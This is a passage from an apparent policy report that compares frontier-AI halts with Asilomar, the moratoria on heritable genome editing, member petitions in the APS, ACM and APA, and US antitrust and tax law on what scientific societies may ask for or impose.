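Critics of Asilomar object mainly to who took part and what they discussed. The organisers invited people who did the research or understood it, and confined the agenda to keeping organisms inside laboratories, which excluded patents, biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. One participant later complained that the meeting did "little or nothing" about what big business would do to universities and society. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points to the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and would have raised that threat. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had made public policy in private. In the critics' view, the scientists kept the right to regulate themselves in exchange for giving up a few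 experiments for a few months.

Defenders can reply that a four-day meeting that also had to settle eugenics and patents would not have agreed on anything. This is probably true, but it does not explain why nobody held the wider discussion afterwards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closest to doing so. In 1976 its council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training. After several months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead with a few more safeguards than the NIH required. The public review took about as long as the scientists' own pause and reached a similar result. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology in the Boston area, academics resented local regulation, but firms and their investors liked its predictability.

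Sources also disagree about why the limits faded. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI-written research, attributes the decline to competition and calls Asilomar a success in rhetoric and a failure in substance. The National Library of Medicine attributes it to the fears having proved exaggerated. Both causes seem to have contributed. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that European scientists worked to loosen the American guidelines while trying to keep Europe from falling behind, but decades of experiments have also not produced the epidemics that people feared in 1974. Scientists would have faced a much harder test if the evidence had pointed to real danger while competitors pressed ahead, which is the situation campaigners expect in frontier AI.

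The criticism about the public's role applies more strongly to Altman and Brockman's proposal, which would let the companies settle the limits among themselves, than to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for public buy-in.

### Heritable genome editing: a halt with an open door

The second case concerns editing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants may inherit the change. Gene therapy on other cells of the body, by contrast, affects only the patient. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made heritable editing practical, and in December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit on it in Washington. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the summit.

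The organisers agreed that laboratory research should continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets almost the same two conditions. Neither the organisers nor the statement specified who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

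In 2017 a consensus study by the US National Academies went a little further, concluding that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight, where parents had no reasonable alternative. In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Why we need a 3-year moratorium on gene-edited babies* (2018), he cited the 2017 report as one reason for thinking he could go ahead. He read the report poorly, since there are simpler ways to protect a child from a parent's HIV. The commentary also disputed his reading, but argued that the experts had been too permissive.

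He Jiankui's case is a warning for anyone drafting a conditional halt on AI. If a society publishes conditions for proceeding but lets each developer judge whether they have been met, the developer most eager to go ahead will be the first to decide that they have.

The summit's organisers condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use. BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing* quotes their definition, under which nations would keep the right to decide but would "voluntarily commit" not to approve any use until certain conditions were met. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, strongly supported the call. The Center for Genetics and Society's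 *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* reports that a few societies did too, including the European Society of Human Genetics and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology. Other scientists opposed it, and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, declined to sign. Nearly all of them agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they disagreed about whether a formal moratorium was the right instrument. AI campaigners will probably meet the same disagreement among people who share their fears.

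In 2020 the US National Academies of medicine and sciences and the Royal Society explained in a joint report that CRISPR may edit some cells of an embryo and miss others. A clinic can remove and test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so it cannot know whether the rest are correct. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the committee found it "difficult to envision" a method of checking them. The committee also noted that few people would benefit, since most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. Undark cites a 2019 estimate of fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States to couples for whom that would not work, although there may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, because of sickle cell disease. The organisers of the third summit, in London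 in 2023, still thought that neither the evidence nor the public debate was sufficient.

### The ten-year call of 2025

On 27 May 2025 three organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), which has more than 4,000 members; the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, the field's main professional society in the United States; and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an advocacy group whose 400-odd members include many biotechnology companies. They argued that the science could not yet ensure safety, that few patients needed heritable editing, and that there was no ethical consensus.

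The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) calls on governments to strengthen legal bans on clinical use, on institutions to deny academic and financial rewards to researchers who go ahead without approval, and on suppliers and regulators to restrict access to the equipment, materials and approvals that such work needs. This is a clear fourth-step endorsement, and some of the sanctions on individuals come close to the fifth step. The call has no legal force, and the three bodies do not appear to have put it to a vote of their members.

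An industry group joined the call for a moratorium because its members' growing business is gene therapy for living patients, not embryo editing. The signatories warned that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. A moratorium would cost most of their members nothing and might protect them. The closest parallel in AI would be a society whose members build specialised tools, such as software for reading medical scans, and fear that a disaster with a frontier model would lead to regulation of everyone. Such a society could support a cap on frontier training with little sacrifice, unless its members' tools ran on frontier models, as many medical products do.

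The call has not stopped commercial interest. In 2025 reporters identified three American startups with ambitions to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. In November, after more such reports, the three organisations repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and asked regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to deny recognition to anyone working outside the established rules. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, but one of them, Cathy Tie, immediately started Origin Genomics. By September it was testing its technology on cells in New York, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. In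 August 2026 *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years. Hunt is the Alliance's chief executive.

No company appears to have announced a pregnancy. The main barrier in the United States is a clause that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving edited embryos. Congress has to renew the clause each year in its spending bills, and has done so for about a decade. Manhattan Genomics openly campaigned to revise it, and Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions.

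Elsewhere, positions on heritable editing have if anything become more cautious. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on it from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. A national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to permit it, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that no country has a law explicitly allowing it.

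### The conditions for a halt, applied to frontier AI

In 1974 a biologist could read two paragraphs and know whether a planned experiment was on the list of those to be halted. The line in heritable genome editing, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, is even clearer. Limits on frontier AI usually depend on how capable a model is, and capability rises by degrees, so developers can argue about which side of the line they are on. A scientific body might do better to list particular acts. It could, for example, ask companies not to let an AI system design and train its successor unless people approve each stage, or not to give a model internet access until someone outside the company has tested it. The Castel Gandolfo declaration of July 2026 moved in this direction by singling out fully automated recursive self-improvement. A board could approve such a list more easily than a general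 cap, but companies could still make models more capable by any method not on it.

A halt is easier to maintain when few laboratories can do the work, and frontier AI meets this condition fairly well. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, whereas He Jiankui needed a small team and an IVF clinic. However, the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls over time, so a fixed limit would apply to more developers every year. The scientists who signed the 1974 call for a halt could stop their own experiments. Most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are employees who cannot stop a training run, and the executives who can do so answer to investors.

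Frontier AI has almost no funder who can enforce a halt. No research agency pays for frontier models, so none can threaten to withdraw its money. Embryo editing is a more useful guide than recombinant DNA, because the effective barriers there are a federal law and, to some extent, control of the tools. The Broad Institute, which licenses CRISPR technologies, forbids its licensees to use them for editing the human germline. Makers of advanced chips or owners of data centres could put a similar clause in their contracts, though they would be turning away some of their largest customers. A society that wanted a halt in AI would therefore have to ask governments or suppliers to act. An appeal to researchers' consciences, which was enough in 1974, would achieve much less.

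Commercial pressure on recombinant DNA research was weak in 1974, and embryo editing to prevent disease is still a small market because so few couples need it. Some supporters of embryo-editing startups hope for a much larger market in taller or cleverer children, and an organiser of a 2025 meeting on embryo editing told Undark that more intelligent people might save the world from AI. Investments in frontier AI are already enormous. The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted suggest that companies will bear the cost of a short pause, but they are much weaker evidence that companies would accept a long one.

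These calls for a halt differed in how the halt would end. The 1974 committee named the evidence that would end the pause and asked for a meeting within months, so nobody had to agree to an indefinite ban. The 2015 summit set conditions but no date, and after eleven years nobody has met them. In 2025 the three organisations chose ten years, which is easy to understand but arbitrary, since embryo editing may still be unsafe in 2035 or become safe sooner. A motion on AI could set both conditions and a review date, and continue the halt past that date only if a named body found that the conditions had not been met.

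Ending a halt also depends on whether anyone can check that its condition has been met. Biologists in 1975 could release weakened bacteria into a test environment and count the survivors, with a target of "one in 100 million". Embryo editing has no such test because checking every cell destroys the embryo, which is a large part of why that halt has lasted so long. AI has nothing comparable to a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, and evaluators can't yet show that a highly capable model will remain under control after testing. A society that followed the 1974 committee's example would call for research on that problem in the same motion as the halt.

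## Members who pressed their society to take a stand

Paul Berg could write to *Science* in 1974 on behalf of a committee because the National Academy of Sciences had asked him for advice. Ordinary members seldom get such an invitation. If they want their society to take a position that its leaders would rather avoid, they usually have to start with a petition, as physicists did in 1967, programmers in 1969 and psychologists in 2008. The physicists lost their vote, though the defeat had less effect than their leaders might have hoped, and the psychologists' win achieved less than they expected.

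### The Schwartz amendment

Early in 1967 Charles Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, wrote to Physics Today urging physicists to discuss the Vietnam War. The magazine rejected the letter. Schwartz recalled in Aaserud's *Interview of Charles Schwartz* (1987) that he then got a hearing before the Council of the American Physical Society (APS), but it changed nothing. He read the society's rules and found that the only thing a small group of members could do was propose a change to the constitution. He circulated a petition among his colleagues at Berkeley and asked about a dozen friends elsewhere to do the same. By late July 248 members had signed, enough to meet the one percent threshold.

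Schwartz's amendment would have let one percent of the members put a resolution "on any matter of concern to the society" to a mail ballot of all members. Schwartz thought this share was too high for an extreme faction to abuse and low enough for "a respectable minority" to reach. The editors of *Physics Today* assumed that the Council would decide what counted as a "matter of concern", but Schwartz held in *Should APS Discuss Public Issues?* that any question one percent of members had signed for was one by definition.

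He gave two reasons for letting the society speak on public issues. Physicists were already in politics, since they asked the government for money and judged one another's requests for it, and a professional society should respond to a crisis that threatened "a general catastrophe", as he believed Vietnam did. He admitted that physicists had no special competence on the war and said they had the same responsibility as everyone else. Campaigners on AI would have to make a similar admission about AI in most societies other than computing societies.

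Opponents mostly argued from the society's mission. Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, thought it would be "a corruption of democracy" if every society joined in political debate, whatever its founding purpose. Robert Pound of Harvard feared confusion about the society's scholarly role, and recalled that he had also opposed taking stands after 1945, when the issue was control of atomic energy (Physics Today's *Controversy Warms as APS Sets Public-Issue Session*). Frederick Seitz, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned that politically minded editors would take over the journals. He wrote that physicists had plenty of other places to express their views as citizens and would reach more people there.

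Other objections were practical. Karl Darrow, a former secretary of the society, wrote in a letter printed below Seitz's that a ballot on an unrelated subject could endanger the society's tax-free status. Each ballot would also cost at least $2,000, and Darrow pointed out that anyone willing to pay for a poll of the members could conduct one using the printed membership list. In the magazine's next issue, a letter writer questioned whether government employees could hold office in a society that took political stands. The writer added that competent physicists disagreed so widely about politics that skill in physics evidently did not improve their political judgment.

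The private poll Darrow suggested would have given Schwartz a count of opinions, but not an official position of the society. The objection about expertise was stronger, because the amendment set no limit on subject. A physicist who wanted the APS to speak about nuclear weapons might still have voted against the amendment for fear of yearly ballots on other subjects.

Ballots went out in May 1968, and members had up to five weeks to return them. The Council enclosed its own statement against the amendment but no reply from the amendment's supporters. Schmidt, Montgomery and colleagues protested in *Electioneering at the polls*, and nine physicists at the University of Pittsburgh, some of whom opposed the amendment, asked for a new vote. The Council replied that it had no guidelines to follow because members had never before proposed an amendment by petition.

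The amendment failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed, about eleven months after Schwartz submitted it. According to APS News' *Consciousness Raising* (2000), members thought the society should not take public stands on social issues. Some may only have objected to letting one percent of members call a vote.

### What the physicists built after the defeat

The Council soon used the result against another campaign. After police beat protesters at the Democratic convention in Chicago in August 1968, 706 members asked the society to move its 1970 meeting out of the city. The Council refused. According to Physics Today, it cited the cost of breaking the hotel contract and argued that moving would be a political act, which the Schwartz vote had shown members did not want. Members who force a ballot on AI and lose can expect the leadership to cite the result for years.

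At least 400 people came to the society's business meeting in New York in February 1969 to press for moving a planned meeting out of Chicago. John Bardeen, the outgoing president, brought a lawyer and a parliamentarian. The Council then polled the whole membership by mail. More than 14,000 of the 25,000 members had voted by late March, a record for the society, and the planned meeting stayed in Chicago.

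Bardeen thought the society should discuss political issues without taking stands on them, which members who wanted more discussion found a useful compromise. Brian Schwartz and Emanuel Maxwell of MIT had drawn up a petition, with 550 signatures, for a division on physics and society. In Physics Today's *Activist Groups Seek Ways To Bring Science into Politics*, they insisted that they wanted a forum for debate, not a way around the society's constitution. By then Charles Schwartz had given up on the APS. With Martin Perl of Stanford and two others, he founded Scientists for Social and Political Action, a network of local groups that could act without anyone's approval.

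A second attempt to amend the society's constitution began in October 1971, when Robert March of the University of Wisconsin submitted a petition with 276 signatures. The amendment would have committed the society to "shun those activities which are judged to contribute harmfully to the welfare of mankind", but it did not specify who would make that judgment. Members rejected it in 1973 (Havens, 1973, *Defeat for professional responsibility amendment*).

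The milder proposals succeeded. The Forum on Physics and Society opened in 1972, and in 1975 the society created the Panel on Public Affairs to advise the Council. *The American Physical Society's Defense of Human Rights* (Gerjuoy, 2015) attributes both to pressure from members, especially younger ones, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew. A subcommittee of the panel soon began writing letters on behalf of persecuted Soviet scientists, which some Council members thought too political. In the early 1980s the Council issued a statement supporting nuclear arms control, and Ronald Reagan's science adviser attacked it.

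It took the society about fifteen years after Schwartz's petition to take a stand on the kind of catastrophe he had in mind. By then it had a panel that could study such questions, and the subject was nuclear weapons, on which physicists were clearly competent.

### Computer People for Peace and the ACM

The programmers who challenged the ACM over Vietnam were less successful than the physicists at getting a formal vote. They organised in New York in 1968 as Computer Professionals for Peace. In October 1970 they replaced "Professionals" with "People" because the old name "smacked of elitism", according to *Computer People for Peace*, an online archive of their newsletter. Collective Action in Tech dates their 320-signature petition to 4 March 1969, the day of a research stoppage at MIT and other universities.

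It is unclear whether a ballot followed. The ACM's present Bylaw 10 would let members demand one, but the accounts of this campaign mention no vote, and the ACM does not appear to have adopted a position on the war. According to Joan Greenbaum, one of the group's founders, pressure from computer workers led the ACM to include panels on the social implications of their work at its 1970 conference. She also says that at one ACM conference the group collected $470 towards bail for Clark Squire, a programmer arrested with other Black Panthers, and that the ACM promised to investigate the case. Communications of the ACM's *News* (1969) reported that members had also begun a petition that year for an ACM committee on the social implications of computing.

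These concessions resemble Bardeen's compromise, since the ACM gave the subject a place on its programme without taking a side. The question came up again in May 1975, when the ACM's president devoted a letter in Communications of the ACM to guidelines for "deeply political/social issues". The association did not set up a standing committee to speak on American policy until the early 1990s, more than twenty years after the petition.

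The activists also tried to influence what people would work on. In 1970 police escorted them out of a computer conference in Atlantic City, where they had carried black balloons reading "Honeywell Kills" to protest against that company's military contracts. At the ACM's conference that September, Schwartz and Perl's network, by then called Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, asked people to pledge not to work for firms with such contracts. The pledge was the same kind of commitment as an obligation on members not to take part in frontier AI, except that people would have made it as individuals. It carried risks that voting does not. According to Greenbaum, FBI agents watched the group and had some members blacklisted, and they could not find work for several years.

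### The psychologists' referendum of 2008

Psychologists achieved much more by asking for a rule about their own profession. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that psychologists could ethically help interrogate national security detainees. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies. The board adopted the report within days, without waiting for the Council of Representatives, which normally sets the association's policy. In 2006 the AMA and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to take part in interrogations.

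Critics first took their case to the American Psychological Association's Council. In 2007 it condemned a list of abusive techniques but rejected a proposal to limit psychologists at the detention sites to treating people. Some members stopped paying their dues. Psychologists for an Ethical APA then turned to the association's petition rule, which let one percent of members put a resolution to a vote of the full membership. Dan Aalbers, Ruth Fallenbaum and Brad Olson wrote a resolution barring psychologists from working in places that held people outside, or in violation of, international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked directly for the detainees or for an independent group protecting human rights.

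The association had already condemned torture, and opponents of the ban did not defend it. They argued that the wording was too broad and could apply to psychologists in ordinary prisons and psychiatric hospitals whenever someone alleged that conditions there were unconstitutional. They also argued that psychologists on site could protect detainees, so the ban would leave them less protected. Employees of frontier AI companies often give a similar reason for staying. The sponsors replied that they did not mean ordinary prisons, and that a psychologist employed by the people running an unlawful prison could not be relied on to protect anyone in it.

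Members received ballots in August 2008 and approved the resolution in September with 59 percent of the vote, 8,792 to 6,157. That majority would not have passed the Schwartz amendment, which needed two thirds. Turnout was low for an association of about 148,000 members, though that figure included students and others who could not vote.

The leadership formally accepted the result. Alan Kazdin, the association's president, wrote to President George W. Bush in October to report the new policy, and the Council made it official in February 2009, within a year of the petition, instead of waiting until August. But the resolution was not part of the ethics code, and the association did not discipline anyone for ignoring it. Its leaders also never declared that Guantánamo Bay was one of the places the resolution covered, and psychologists continued to work there.

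The campaigners kept going, but the decisive pressure came from outside the association. In 2014 the journalist James Risen published emails suggesting that association officials had coordinated with the government on interrogation policy. The board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, to investigate. His report, released in July 2015, concluded that the ethics director and other officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the 2005 guidelines loose, mainly to please the department, which employs many psychologists. Hoffman did not find that the officials knew about the CIA's abusive interrogations, but he said they had avoided finding out. Several of the people he blamed deny the findings and sued for defamation.

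In August 2015, with one vote against, the Council barred psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. It also applied the 2008 rule to Guantánamo by name, while allowing psychologists to treat military personnel there. Around the end of the year, the US military stopped using psychologists in interrogations and detainee care at Guantánamo. The referendum took about seven years to change what psychologists did there. Without it, the Council would have had to debate from scratch whether to limit where members could work.

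Members petitioned against the leadership's policy and won a vote for an endorsement at the fifth step, an obligation on members. The case also shows the risk of relying on staff to carry out a rule they opposed. A society that told its members not to train models above some limit would need to say who decides which projects the rule covers and what happens to a member who joins one.

### How the APS handles such demands now

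The APS has made it easy for a member to propose a statement and impossible for members to force a vote on one. The American Physical Society's *Board and Council Joint Oversight Policies and Procedures* (2026), adopted in April, provide three routes to a public statement:

| Route | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Members' part | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy statement of the society | Panel on Public Affairs | The Board, then the Board and the Council again after members comment | Any member may propose one, and all have at least 30 days to comment | Reviewed after five years |
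| Board statement, for urgent matters | The Board or its executive committee, with the panel's leaders | The Board | No comment period | One year, not renewable |
| Statement by a unit, such as a division or forum | A subcommittee of the unit | Two thirds of the unit's executive committee, then the Board | Any member of the unit may propose one, and all its members have at least 30 days to comment | Reviewed after five years |

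Suppose a physicist wants the APS to support a conditional halt on frontier AI. Under the first route, she sends a proposal to the panel, which may decline to write a draft but must tell her if it does. If the panel writes one, the Council comments and the Board votes. The panel then reads the members' comments and may revise the text, leave it alone or recommend dropping it. The Board and the Council must both approve the final version. Neither may edit the text at any stage. They can only send it back with written objections, and two rejections normally end the process. Opponents therefore cannot soften a halt into a call for safety testing, as delegates at the AMA could.

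The panel considers the arguments in members' comments rather than counting them as votes. If 5,000 members wrote in favour and 500 against, it could still conclude that the 500 had the better arguments. This protects the society from an organised minority that floods the comment period, but it also leaves a majority with no way to overrule the leadership.

Schwartz's method would not work today either. One percent of members may still propose a constitutional amendment, but the Board and the Council now decide whether to adopt it. Members have 30 days to comment but do not vote.

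The rules on conflicts of interest could matter even more for AI. Anyone with a financial or other interest that could significantly impair their objectivity must withdraw from drafting, commenting and voting, and the society's president settles disputes. A panel member who works for an AI company would probably have to withdraw from work on a statement about AI limits. That would address the suspicion that industry had weakened the text, but it would also exclude some of the physicists who know most about frontier models.

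Other societies still let members vote on resolutions. Under the bylaws of the American Sociological Association, three percent of voting members can bring a resolution on public policy. The Council must discuss it and, if it disapproves, can put its own alternative on the same ballot. The result counts only if at least ten percent of voting members take part. These rules would have prevented two of the complaints about earlier votes, because members can compare the leadership's text with the petitioners' and a tiny turnout cannot commit the whole society.

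### Member campaigns on AI

As of December 2026, no scientific society appears to have held a member ballot on limits to frontier AI, and no petition for one seems to have become public. The people closest to the technology have organised outside scientific societies, as Schwartz did in 1969. For instance, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* appealed directly to the US government.

The closest thing to a campaign within science is the mathematicians' appeal to the Royal Society in September 2026 to declare an emergency. They had an unusual reason to act, because AI had been solving well-known problems in their own field. They could speak from direct experience about how fast the systems were improving, but not about whether anyone could control them. A declaration of emergency does not fit any of the five steps until somebody specifies what should follow from it. The Royal Society could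 agree that the situation is urgent and respond with a conference, roughly as the ACM did in 1970.

The Royal Society's handling of an earlier campaign suggests that it would be cautious. In early 2025 more than 3,000 scientists signed an open letter questioning whether Elon Musk, a fellow since 2018, should remain one, given his public conduct and his part in cuts to American research. Two fellows had already resigned over this. The society called a meeting of fellows that March, which more than 150 attended, but took no action against Musk. Most of the signatories were not fellows and had no vote. The mathematicians' appeal would be harder to set aside if fellows brought it to a meeting as a motion that others could vote on.

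## What the law lets a society ask for or impose

A society could tell its members not to work on frontier AI, as the American Psychological Association told its members not to work at unlawful detention sites. In the United States, this would be legally riskier than asking Congress to stop the work. Antitrust law leaves societies almost entirely free to ask the government for a limit, but members who agree among themselves to hold back from a line of business may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal law against restraints of trade.

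### Asking the government for a limit

Lawyers call the protection for such requests the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1950s, railroads in Pennsylvania ran a publicity campaign against truckers, partly through groups that only looked independent, and persuaded the governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even by people who want to hurt their competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this to lobbying executive officials.

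Because motive does not matter, the ACM could ask Congress for a cap on frontier training even if some of its members worked for companies that would profit from one. The AMA could do the same without having to prove it was not protecting doctors' incomes.

The legal protection for lobbying ends when a society's members put economic pressure on the government. In 1983, lawyers whom Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor clients refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though its purpose was to obtain legislation. Members who agreed to stop work at AI companies until Congress passed a cap on AI development would run a similar risk.

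Votes on technical standards are not fully protected either. In 1980 a maker of steel conduit, the piping that holds electrical wires, helped to recruit 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won 394 to 390. Although many governments adopt the code as law, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the company had no antitrust immunity, because it had used a private body's vote to shut out a competitor. An AI company that recruited people to sway an IEEE ballot on how to measure capability could face the same claim. Campaigners with no economic interest in the result would face much less risk of one.

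### How much a society may lobby

Tax law limits how much some societies may lobby. The ACM, the IEEE, AAAI, the American Physical Society and the National Academy of Sciences are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what these societies do, and they may not support candidates at all. The AMA and the ABA are business leagues under section 501(c)(6). They may lobby without limit on matters that affect their members' common interests, but members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for it.

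Since 1976, most charities have been able to replace the vague "substantial part" test with a fixed scale:

| Annual spending on the charity's purposes | Share it may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20 percent |
| Next $500,000 | 15 percent |
| Next $500,000 | 10 percent |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5 percent, up to a total of $1 million |

A society that spends $5 million a year could spend up to $400,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $100,000 on urging the public to contact legislators. The limit is $1 million for any society that spends $17 million or more a year, so the IEEE, which spends hundreds of millions, would have the same limit as a society that spends $17 million.

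Under this scale, only attempts to influence legislation count. A society can ask a regulator or the president to act, or publish a balanced analysis that reaches a conclusion, without using any of its allowance. Lobbying on a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts once American officials start negotiating it. Karl Darrow warned physicists in the 1960s that a political ballot could endanger their society's tax status, but that risk would be small today because passing a resolution and sending it to Congress costs very little. A charity that wanted to lobby more could set up a separate business league, as the American Psychological Association has done.

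### Agreeing not to take part

If the ACM amended its Code of Ethics so that it could expel any member who trained a model above an agreed limit, a court could treat the rule as an agreement among members to withhold their labour from companies that compete with one another. The Justice Department could sue, and so could a company that was unable to hire. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Being a nonprofit is no defence. Being a learned profession is no defence either, as the Supreme Court held in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) when it struck down a bar's minimum fees.

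The ACM would probably argue that it was protecting the public, a defence engineers have already tried. In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) added a ban on competitive bidding to its code of ethics. Until a client had chosen an engineer, members could not quote a price that the client might compare with others, and they had to withdraw if the client insisted. The government sued in 1972. The society, which had about 69,000 members when the case reached the Supreme Court, argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work that endangered the public.

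In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The trial judge had struck down the ban without deciding whether this was true, and the justices approved of that approach. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that under the "rule of reason", which judges apply to restraints that are not plainly illegal, they may consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. He called the safety argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and wrote that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the law, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm.

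This reasoning is a serious problem for anyone who wants a society to impose a halt. A common argument for limiting frontier AI, which *Pacing the Frontier* also makes, is that competition pushes companies to go faster than is safe. The engineers made the same kind of argument and lost. A judge who followed Stevens could rule against the ACM without hearing any evidence about what a future model might do.

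The case also shows that a society could lose the right to publish some of its opinions. The engineers said they had never enforced the ban, but the trial judge found that they had policed it through communications with members and clients. The court's order then prohibited the society from issuing any official opinion that even implied competitive bidding was unethical. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed that the ban was illegal but thought the order violated the society's freedom of speech. The other justices who took part disagreed with him on the speech question. The government accepted that the engineers could still try to influence public officials.

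Under Stevens's opinion, an engineer could still decide alone not to quote a price, just as a researcher can decide alone not to join an AI company. Congress could also pursue the society's aim through legislation, and it had already told federal agencies to choose engineers by a method much like the society's. NSPE later concluded from the ruling that safety and quality belong in regulatory standards.

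### The case against the AMA's ethics code

In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the American Medical Association (AMA) over ethics rules that limited doctors' advertising, kept them from certain kinds of salaried or contract work, and restricted their partnerships with non-physicians. The AMA said that the rules protected patients and that, as a nonprofit, it was outside the commission's authority.

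In 1979 the commission rejected both arguments. It found that the rules deprived patients of information about prices and services and hindered new ways of organising care, such as prepaid health plans. It also found that the AMA served its members' financial interests closely enough to fall under the commission's authority. The AMA had to stop enforcing the restrictions, but it could still write reasonable guidelines against false or deceptive advertising. A federal appeals court upheld the order with some changes in 1980, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place in 1982 by a 4–4 vote, which set no national precedent.

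The AMA also asked Congress to take the professions out of the FTC's reach. The House agreed in 1982, but the Senate refused.

The AMA's restrictions on contract work are the closest parallel to a ban on frontier work, because they concerned whom members could work for and on what terms. But they protected doctors from cheaper competitors, while a ban on frontier work would make members give up some very well-paid jobs.

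### Arguments for treating a safety rule differently

That difference might help a society in court. When the justices ruled against the Washington lawyers in 1990, they contrasted them with Black residents of Mississippi who had boycotted white merchants to win civil rights and had "sought no special advantage for themselves". Researchers who gave up high salaries would look more like the boycotters. The comparison would be weaker if many of the rule's supporters worked for companies that were behind their competitors, since they would benefit if the leading companies had to stop.

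Courts have also become more patient with professional rules. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges should not quickly condemn a limit on dentists' advertising, because patients find it hard to check dentists' claims and the limit might improve competition. A society could similarly argue that its members' safety tests help customers choose among AI systems. That argument would be harder to make for a halt, which would keep better products from reaching customers.

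The most useful precedent for a society may be another case the AMA lost, in which several chiropractors sued over a rule that made it unethical for doctors to cooperate with them. The federal appeals court in Chicago let the AMA defend the rule on grounds of patient care, but required it to show that its concern was genuine and reasonable, that this concern was its main motive, and that no less restrictive measure would have worked. The AMA failed, partly because it had not shown that educating the public would not have been enough. Under the same test, a society that banned frontier work would have to explain why asking Congress for a law was not enough. Other courts need not accept this defence, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it.

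A rule that has little effect on a market is also hard to challenge under antitrust law. The AMA's ban on taking part in executions and the psychologists' ban on interrogations do not appear to have led to antitrust suits. The ACM could argue that its rule would have little effect because many people who train frontier models are not members, and those it expelled could keep their jobs. But this defence works only if the rule does not slow anyone's AI development.

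A compulsory licensing body could make such a rule effective, but it would need state backing. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina board run mostly by practising dentists could be liable under antitrust law for driving out cheaper teeth-whitening businesses, because no state official had actively supervised it. A unified bar would also have to respect *Keller*'s limits on compulsory dues.

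### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim to represent other subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs rely mostly on events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, as evidence that coordination began earlier.

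The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By that test, a society could safely ask for a cap but would be at risk if it hosted a meeting where companies promised one another to slow down.

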